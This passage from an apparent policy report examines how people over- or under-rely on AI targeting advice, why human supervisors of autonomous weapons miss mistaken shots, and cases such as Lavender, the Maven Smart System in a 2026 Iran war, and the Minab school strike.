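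Investigators must also decide whether to count all mistaken engagements or only those in which the weapon broke a rule. CNA cites an early study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, but were never at fault. A weapon could similarly follow its rules every time and still hit the wrong people. For those people, the total number of mistaken engagements matters more.

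A count of mistaken shots is incomplete without the shots that a system rightly or wrongly withheld, since a weapon that never fires makes no mistaken shots at all. Suppose a crew and a machine each face 1,000 harmless aircraft and 50 hostile ones:

| Result | Crew | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless aircraft attacked | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless aircraft rightly spared | 995 | 998 |
| Hostile aircraft attacked | 45 | 30 |
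| Hostile aircraft wrongly spared | 5 | 20 |

If a mistaken shot is as bad as sparing a hostile aircraft, the crew does better, with a total loss of 10 against the machine's 22. If a mistaken shot is nine times as bad, the machine does better, with a loss of 38 against the crew's 50. The two are equal when it is five times as bad, so which is better depends on how bad a mistaken shot is as well as on the number of errors.

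Correct decisions not to fire are the hardest part of this table to fill in, because they rarely lead to an inquiry. The public knows about the third F/A-18 that Gettysburg targeted only because the ship had fired at two others. Armed forces could keep the sensor recordings from routine encounters, establish afterwards what each aircraft was, and replay the recordings to crews and software. Crews and software would then face the same aircraft, including the thousands at which nobody fired, though crews in a simulator may behave differently from crews under attack because they know that nobody will die.

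## How much do people trust a machine's advice about targets?

Most weapons combine a machine's classification with some human judgement, so the number of mistaken shots depends partly on how people treat the machine's advice. A crew that always accepts the advice will fire at targets the machine has misidentified, but ignoring it means losing the benefit of whatever the machine does better. In the main experiments, volunteers identify aircraft or other targets on a screen, receive advice from a computer or a human analyst, and may then change their answer.

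### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for discussing trust in automation comes from *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. It distinguishes the ordinary use of automation from misuse, which is relying on it too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. Switching off an alarm after too many false warnings may be disuse. The paper also describes abuse, in which managers or designers automate a task without considering the people who have to work with the result.

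Automation bias is a kind of misuse. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is a kind of disuse, in which a person rejects a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than their own judgement.

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude influences what people do but does not determine it. An operator may ignore a system they trust because looking out of the window is easier, or follow one they distrust because they have no time to do anything else.

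An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation, which is harder than matching its average reliability. Suppose an aid correctly identifies 99% of ordinary tracks but only 40% of friendly aircraft with broken transponders. Such aircraft are rare, so the aid's overall accuracy might be 95%. An operator who is 95% confident in every answer is right on average, but trusts the aid far too much when a friendly aircraft's transponder has failed.

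How much people say they trust a machine on a questionnaire may differ widely from how much they rely on it in an experiment. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

### Why a better aid can mean less checking

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checking a good aid takes effort and nearly always confirms its advice, so it comes to feel like a waste of time.

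Suppose an aid gives advice on 1,000 contacts and gets 100 of them wrong. Its users are wary and catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. Engineers then improve the aid until it gets only 20 wrong, but the users now check so rarely that they catch just four, and 16 get through. The aid's errors have fallen by four-fifths, but the errors that get through have fallen by only one-fifth, because the users now accept 80% of the wrong answers instead of 20%.

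Checking less can be sensible. If an aid is right 99% of the time and its user 90% of the time, a user who overrules it at every disagreement will be wrong more often than one who follows it. But if conditions change and the aid becomes less accurate, its users will probably keep checking it as little as they did when it was reliable.

People who use a targeting aid may also learn to make its mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes an experiment in which people did a classification task with a biased AI and kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. The bias also spread to ambiguous cases. The task was not military, but the result suggests that someone who learned to recognise aircraft alongside a flawed system may be bad at catching its errors.

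### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on advice about targets. It included about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

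Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. Some advisers had "extensive testing and training" in the task, while others were still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct. In a few rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

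People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with people's background in AI. The researchers measured this background with a quiz and questions about people's exposure to AI and experience using it. According to their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most.

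Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete novices are wary of AI, people with some knowledge are too impressed by it, and experts know when to question it.

The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who was wrong should change after good advice. The paper reports that, among people who did badly during practice, accurate use of the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI grew, which supports the idea that experts use advice better. However, there were few experts. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so the 16% figure comes from a small group. The researchers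 also did not assign knowledge at random, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways that affect how they take advice.

Whether the advice came from a human or an AI mattered less than one might expect. A well-tested human analyst persuaded people most often, but when the adviser was still in training, people were more likely to follow the AI than the human.

Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after advice from an AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed them more than 25% of the time, at about the same rate whether or not the AI was described as well tested. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers only 18% of the time. They paid attention to the description of the AI, changing their answers about 20% of the time if it was said to be well tested and 16% if it was not.

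### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a required course on international relations, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

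The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians, but Kahn and colleagues give two sets of figures for this without explaining the difference. Their summary tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The two sets probably use different denominators. For civilians, the text gives 12.1% for AI advice and 11.1% for human advice, which add up to almost exactly the 23% in the table. That would happen if the researchers divided the changes after each kind of advice by all the rounds with advice of either kind. The cadets' figures fit this explanation only roughly.

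Either way, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. According to the text's figures, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. If the text's rates are half the true ones, the figures for cadets are nearer 17% and 9%, but the ratio is the same. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no clear difference to the cadets.

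To count errors, the researchers looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer:

| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 45.1% | 44.4% |

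The first error rate understates how often people follow wrong advice. The number of rounds used to calculate it matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. In about half of those, the advice was correct, so nobody could have followed a wrong recommendation. In a model limited to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, civilians followed the advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

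The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, because they must include many rounds in which cadets agreed with the AI. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. But cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so they can hardly have started with the wrong answer in nearly all of those 258 rounds. In many of the 229, the cadet must have been right already and kept that answer when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but counting agreement as aversion is a further problem. The figures therefore do not support the paper's conclusions that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that cadets were no less averse to algorithms than civilians.

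They also cite the USS Vincennes as a real case of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected the computer's correct identification. The Navy's inquiry instead described sailors misreading or misreporting data that the system had recorded correctly.

### Better judges of AI, or better at the task?

Kahn and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that cadets have better calibrated trust in AI, perhaps because of their training. But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. The civilians got only 52% of their practice rounds right, close to the 50% expected by chance. Many had apparently not learned the task and were guessing, so it made sense for them to take advice.

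People who trust an AI equally can have good reason to respond to its advice in opposite ways. Suppose that friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common, that neither the participant nor the AI is biased towards one answer, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the participant should side with whichever is right more often. If a civilian with 52% accuracy and a cadet with 77% accuracy both believe that the AI is right 65% of the time, the civilian should give way at every disagreement and the cadet should never do so.

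Cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. This is the best evidence that something besides skill contributed to the difference. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, because a good participant and someone who guesses can both easily score three out of five. Adjusting for these scores therefore removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest would show up as an effect of West Point.

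In the larger experiment, civilians with perfect practice scores also changed their answers less and paid more attention to whether the AI was well tested. Some of what looks like military judgement is therefore probably skill at the task. Skill may not explain all of it, because the cadets distinguished more sharply between the two descriptions of the AI.

The groups are also hard to compare because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In between, chatbots became everyday tools, and many people saw them give wrong answers confidently. On balance, the civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets slightly disagreed. The cadets may have learned that view at West Point, but they may also have learned it from three years of using chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI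 had probably not changed much either, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from tools that had appeared since 2022. If familiarity affects reliance on AI, as Horowitz and Kahn found, the three-year gap could have affected the comparison.

However, the newer study gives little support to that earlier finding. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for other differences. But they tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a peak in the middle, and they had 870 observations, compared with tens of thousands in the larger experiment.

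The cadets were also mostly men and all attended an American academy, while the civilians were mostly women and came from nine countries. The comparison makes it fairly likely that these cadets resisted bad advice better than the earlier civilians, but it does not show that military education was the reason. To test that, researchers could randomly choose half of a class of cadets to receive AI training before the experiment and the other half after it.

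Even the cadets' attention to testing calls for some caution, because they were responding to a claim about the system, not to its performance. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct separately from how they described the adviser, so in this experiment an AI described as well tested was no more accurate than one described as untested. The cadets could not have known this, and relying more on a tested system is usually sensible. But an army that issues a system with an inflated accuracy figure could expect soldiers like these to believe it.

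### Advice on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants decide whether to shoot, which the aircraft experiments had not done. They ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 people in a laboratory and the other with 423 people online, and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

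In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each. Four had a symbol marking enemies and four had one marking civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were right.

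Holbrook and colleagues found that when the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. They reversed their decision about whether to kill at similar rates. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were correct, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Accuracy fell more online, from 65.0% to 41.3%.

These rates are well above those in the aircraft experiments. The advice there also contradicted people's answers about half the time, because it was right or wrong at random. Even if people changed their answers only after a disagreement, the nine-country sample did so in at most 46% of disagreements, and the cadets in at most about 28%. The rates were probably lower partly because aircraft-spotters could compare the picture with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. But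 the studies differ in too many ways to separate this effect from others.

Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust, and following the advice did lower accuracy, because the advice was worthless. But it was less foolish from the participants' point of view, since it normally makes sense to defer when unsure to someone who seems more capable. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

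They also had little chance of discovering that the robot was useless. A participant who was right 72% of the time would agree with a robot that was right 90% of the time in about eight of 12 rounds. The random robot agreed in about six, a difference few people would notice.

The decision to fire is harder to excuse. In the laboratory, people who changed their identification to match the robot's were no more confident than before, at about 48 out of 100. If that number is roughly a probability, and killing civilians is much worse than letting enemies go, they should have withdrawn whatever the robot said. Participants did show some caution, since those who first thought they had seen civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who first thought they had seen enemies. The published rates combine changes towards firing with changes towards withdrawing, so they do not show how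 many people fired while this unsure.

The robot's form made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. Online, people deferred 67.9% of the time to a humanlike robot that talked and gestured, and 65.1% of the time to a plain machine that displayed its answers as text. People who thought the robot was intelligent followed its advice more. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have resisted a person's random advice any better.

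### Officers' opinions and cadets' choices

Surveys of serving officers give a more sceptical picture. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has studied their attitudes with conjoint experiments, which describe imaginary systems to each person and vary the features at random to find out which ones affect the answers. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against an enemy about as strong as the United States. Lushenko varied nine features covering how a force used the technology, what resulted and who oversaw it, according to the Modern War Institute's edition of the article.

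For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach senior officers, about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions. The October 2023 survey found that they trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

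The survey does contradict the idea that officers hold uncritical opinions about AI. But Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to work, and a survey records only what people say they would do. An officer who writes on a questionnaire that human control is important may still accept a machine's target at three in the morning. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve systems they do not trust.

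*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 US military cadets spent three months on command exercises with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21. At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose, on a five-point scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice.

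After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share who changed was 48.8% with the robot adviser and 47.6% with the human one. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original choice.

Tossell and colleagues conclude that a robot can influence moral decisions, but their design makes it hard to say how much. Every cadet received advice, so nobody knows how many would have changed their choice simply because they were asked again. The groups are also too small to rule out a difference of 25 percentage points between robot and human advisers. The cadets were choosing between values, where no answer was plainly wrong, so the experiment does not measure how easily advice can persuade an operator to make a mistake of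 fact, such as believing that an airliner is a bomber.

Still, the aircraft experiment at West Point also found little difference between human and machine advisers. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice. Warning soldiers specifically about AI would not correct that tendency, and replacing the software with a human analyst who was wrong just as often might not reduce errors much.

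### From simulations to combat

Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect them to identify aircraft differently from people who do it for a living. The West Point results weaken that argument, because even cadets, who are not yet trained operators, did the task much better and reacted differently to advice. The percentages from one group evidently do not apply to another, and an experienced air-defence crew might differ from both.

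The advice in these experiments was also much less accurate than a force would accept from real equipment. It was wrong about half the time, while an aid in service might be wrong once in several hundred cases. Soldiers who had used such an aid for months would have good reason to rely on it and might follow a rare mistake more readily than any of these volunteers, so the experiments could understate the problem. But soldiers may learn during training where their equipment tends to fail, which the volunteers could not do.

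The effect of danger on trust is hard to predict. Holbrook and colleagues say their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. They suspect stress would make people rely more on machines, but they did not test this. A frightened crew might follow the first warning they get, or ignore the computer because they already expect to see something else.

Armed forces also decide how much their members may doubt a machine. The Patriot crews of 2003 were trained to trust their system. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures which make soldiers rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies will lead to mistakes even if no individual is biased. The number of staff matters too. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that helps find targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance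 of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Twenty people cannot check each target as thoroughly as 2,000 could, even if they trust the system only as much as they should.

The direction of some effects probably does carry over to combat. People deferred more when they were unsure of their own answer or thought the adviser was competent, and it is hard to see why combat would reverse this. A crew that has a poor view of the target and thinks highly of its computer is therefore likely to follow the computer's mistakes. How often this would happen is unknown, and the figures of 8%, 18% and 58% from these experiments are not estimates of it.

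None of these experiments tested errors of omission, because participants always answered first and could change their answer only after receiving advice. Their task resembled that of someone using a decision-support system, who must approve a target before anything happens. The operator of a supervised autonomous weapon instead has to notice that the weapon is about to attack the wrong target, perhaps without any warning from it, and stop it in time.

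## Can a human supervisor stop a mistaken shot in time?

If the operator of a supervised autonomous weapon is still deciding when time runs out, the weapon fires. To stop a mistaken shot, or reject a mistaken recommendation from software, an operator must have enough time to examine the target and must notice that something is wrong.

### How many seconds are left

A missile that a radar first detects at 30 km arrives in 100 seconds if it flies at 300 m/s, and in about 33 seconds at 900 m/s. The supervisor gets only part of that time. Suppose the battery has to hit the missile at least 3 km away, and its computer takes 6 seconds to form a reliable track and 4 to classify it. The interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, so it takes 3 seconds to fly 3 km.

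| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first detection to impact | 100 | 33 |
| Missile's last 3 km, when it is too close to hit | 10 | 3 |
| Detection and tracking | 6 | 6 |
| Classification | 4 | 4 |
| Interceptor's flight | 3 | 3 |
| Left for review | 77 | 17 |

These figures are invented, except for the range and the two speeds. In the 17 seconds, the supervisor has to notice the alert, read the display, think of a reason to doubt it, look for other evidence and press a button. In 2003, a Patriot crew had about a minute and still shot down a British Tornado by mistake.

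A careful commander would also want time for a second interceptor in case the first misses. If the crew needs 3 seconds to see that the first has missed, the battery must fire it earlier. That leaves about 69 seconds for review against the slower missile but less than 6 against the faster one. Low-flying missiles may come over the horizon much closer than 30 km. At 15 km, even with no allowance for a second interceptor, the review time for the faster missile falls to about a third of a second. If four fast missiles arrive together at 30 km, a lone supervisor has about 4 seconds for each.

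A supervisor has none of this time if the radar misses the target. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait about 20 minutes after a loudspeaker announced the all-clear. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that if designers give a decision to a computer because people are too slow to make it, people will also be too slow to check it as it happens. They can judge only whether the computer's behaviour looks broadly acceptable.

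### Why supervisors miss rare errors

More time does not help a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth studied the loss of vigilance that wartime radar operators experienced when watching for submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Citing this work, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

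Mackworth's volunteers knew to expect several double steps an hour. If a weapon fires ten times a week and makes one mistake in 1,000 engagements, its supervisor has to catch one mistake about every two years.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested something closer to a supervisor's job in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants steered and managed fuel in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally failed to report a fault. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. Real weapons are likely to resemble the constant system, since engineers try to make them consistently reliable.

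Supervisors may also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system to help with navigation decisions, then made it fail. Those who had relied on it most understood the situation less well and took longer to decide on their own. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from working through a problem to watching a machine do it. Participants who had kept more of the decision for themselves lost less awareness, which suggests that a crew should do some of the identification even when the computer could do all of it.

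Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who takes over from a machine usually does so because something unusual has happened, and so needs more skill than before. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had more than four minutes to respond, but they stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. An air-defence operator who has spent a year watching a computer identify aircraft may be no better prepared to do it alone.

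Even an alert and skilled supervisor faces the base-rate problem, in which most alarms about a rare event are false. Suppose a missile defence weapon makes one mistake in 1,000 engagements, and its supervisor stops 95% of mistaken shots and 2% of correct ones. For each mistaken shot the supervisor stops, they also stop about 20 correct ones. Each correct shot stopped lets a real missile through, so commanders may well tell the supervisor to interfere less.

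Somebody must also act on the doubt. In 2024, the officer in charge of the watch on USS Gettysburg failed to do so for almost five minutes, although others in the strike group had spotted the mistake.

### A simple model of supervision

Let E be the number of mistaken shots that a machine would make on its own, and m the share that the supervisor fails to stop. Then

mistaken shots that get through = E × m.

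If an autonomous weapon would fire 100 mistaken shots and its supervisor misses 20% of them, 20 are fired. A lack of time raises the share missed. A supervisor who catches 80% of the mistakes they review, but has time to review only half of the 100, stops 40, so 60 are fired.

The model also shows why it matters where the supervisor's information comes from. Suppose a share c of the machine's mistakes come from faults that also corrupt the supervisor's display, such as a false radar track, and the supervisor catches none of these. If m is now the share of the other mistakes that the supervisor misses, the number that get through is E × (c + (1 − c) × m). For 100 mistakes:

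| Share that also misleads the supervisor (c) | Get through if m = 20% | Get through if m = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 60 | 55 |
| 90% | 92 | 91 |

When the supervisor and the machine get nearly all their information from the same display, training that halves the supervisor's lapses prevents only one mistaken shot in 100. Adding a camera, or a telephone line to whoever controls friendly aircraft, could prevent dozens in 100 by lowering c.

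Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, says in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* that people surrounded by screens they do not fully understand come to rely on what the AI presents to them, although they are supposed to be overseeing it. In the same article, Peter Burt, a researcher at the campaign group Drone Wars UK, warns that operators may be unable to monitor or override a system that automates too many functions. Neither gives a figure for how often these problems occur.

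Supervision can lead to more mistaken shots if designers accept a less accurate machine because a person is watching it. If E doubles from 100 to 200 and the supervisor misses 60% of the mistakes, 120 get through, compared with 100 from the more accurate machine with nobody watching.

A force could measure m instead of guessing it. Airports test baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images and counting how many the screeners spot. An air-defence unit could similarly insert mislabelled friendly aircraft into its exercises, which would also give supervisors practice at catching a mistake they may never have seen.

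### Lavender

When software recommends buildings or people to attack, the time for review usually depends more on how many targets each person has to check than on how fast the target moves. The best-known dispute about this concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

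The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Later reporting also disputes the claim that reviews were very short. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted under the rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote and do not examine the controversy further.

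Outsiders cannot settle the matter, but these accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a directive can require an independent check that some officers rush. A longer review also might not remove the concern about accepted confidence levels. If commanders accept people with a score of 0.9 as targets, and the scores are well calibrated, about one in ten of the people with that score is not a militant. A longer review would catch those mistakes only if the analyst had evidence that the system had not already used.

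A short review would be tempting because it saves so much time. One analyst spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, the same list would take more than 100 analysts a month of 12-hour days.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports from unnamed sources that US forces used Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and that Anthropic's language model Claude ran on it.

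More is known about the pace of the attacks than about how people reviewed them. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. US forces struck more than 1,000 on the first day, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

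These rates do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets long before the war. The number of reviewers matters just as much. Twenty people each working a 12-hour day could give each of 342 targets about 42 minutes of one person's time, but each of 1,000 targets only about 14. Central Command, which ran the campaign, does not appear to have published how many people reviewed the targets.

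Accounts differ on how much time Maven saved. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports a stronger claim by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that AI helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. The two figures may describe different tasks.

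Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks armed forces have mainly used the time saved by faster preparation to produce more targets. A team that saves three hours compiling a target list could instead spend them checking it. Feldstein told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to confirm that a target is legitimate, but he gave no figure.

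Officials say that people approved the attacks. A Central Command spokesman told Manson that AI first screened data so that human analysts could concentrate on analysis and verification. In a statement reported by NDTV, the Pentagon said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements could be true whether the review was careful or hurried.

The share of recommended targets that people rejected would be more informative. If staff turned down one in 20, they were evidently making their own decisions. If they approved every one, the recommendations may have been excellent or the checks a formality, and investigators would have to look at individual cases to find out which. Newsmax reports that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance in the war.

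Faster targeting can also lead to more mistaken attacks, even if nobody becomes more careless. Suppose 1% of recommended targets are wrong and reviewers miss half of those. A campaign against 1,300 targets then includes six or seven mistaken attacks, and a campaign against 13,000 includes 65. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that if AI simply copies what military staff already do, "it can speed up that type of error."

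### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times, though other counts differ slightly. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that officials meant to delay the findings until after the elections, though the Pentagon said its investigation was still going on. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings had still not been released.

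A United Nations fact-finding mission published its own conclusions in September. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts believe the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, rather than missing the naval base next door. If so, the error lay in the choice of target. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that US forces relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not adequately verify it. The mission called this more than negligence and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US State Department rejected the report.

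The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to reporters for the Los Angeles Times article. They said US intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a military compound and never corrected the entry. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 new walls separated the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

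The officials blamed hurried planning as well as the old data. They also said the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, and nobody from those teams had reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have saved the school.

The officials made a narrower claim about AI than many headlines suggest. They said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. If that is right, those staff took the lack of a warning to mean the intelligence was sound, which is a form of automation bias. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

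The Straits Times credits the finding of over-reliance on AI to a Bloomberg News investigation. That investigation closely matches the Los Angeles Times account, so the two are probably the same reporting and not independent confirmation. The evidence for outdated intelligence is much stronger, because the satellite images support it. Staff entered the school into Maven with the site's old military label, and it later appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. However, no published evidence shows that AI misidentified the school or chose it without human approval.

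The case resembles the bottom row of the table above, in which person and machine share nearly all their errors. Analysts, lawyers and commanders may each review a target, but if they all start from the same wrong label, the later reviews add little. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent picture of the site. Nobody had corrected the entry in the years before the war.

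A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies. This function would help most if it used information from outside the military database. Targeting experts cited by NDTV suggest automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch.

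## How could one mistaken shot widen a conflict?

When a supervisor fails to stop a mistaken shot, the first harm is the deaths it causes. Whether more fighting follows depends largely on what the other side's leaders conclude happened and how they decide to respond.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

HCSS, a Dutch research institute, calls it vertical escalation when a conflict becomes more intense, and horizontal escalation when it spreads to new places or domains, such as cyberspace.

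*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a study for the US Air Force, also divides escalation by what the people responsible meant to do. Escalation is deliberate if they widen the fighting on purpose. It is inadvertent if they act intentionally but don't expect the enemy to see the act as escalation. For instance, a force might bomb a radar that it considers ordinary air defence, without knowing that the enemy relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental if the act itself was a mistake, as when a battery shoots down an airliner it took for a bomber.

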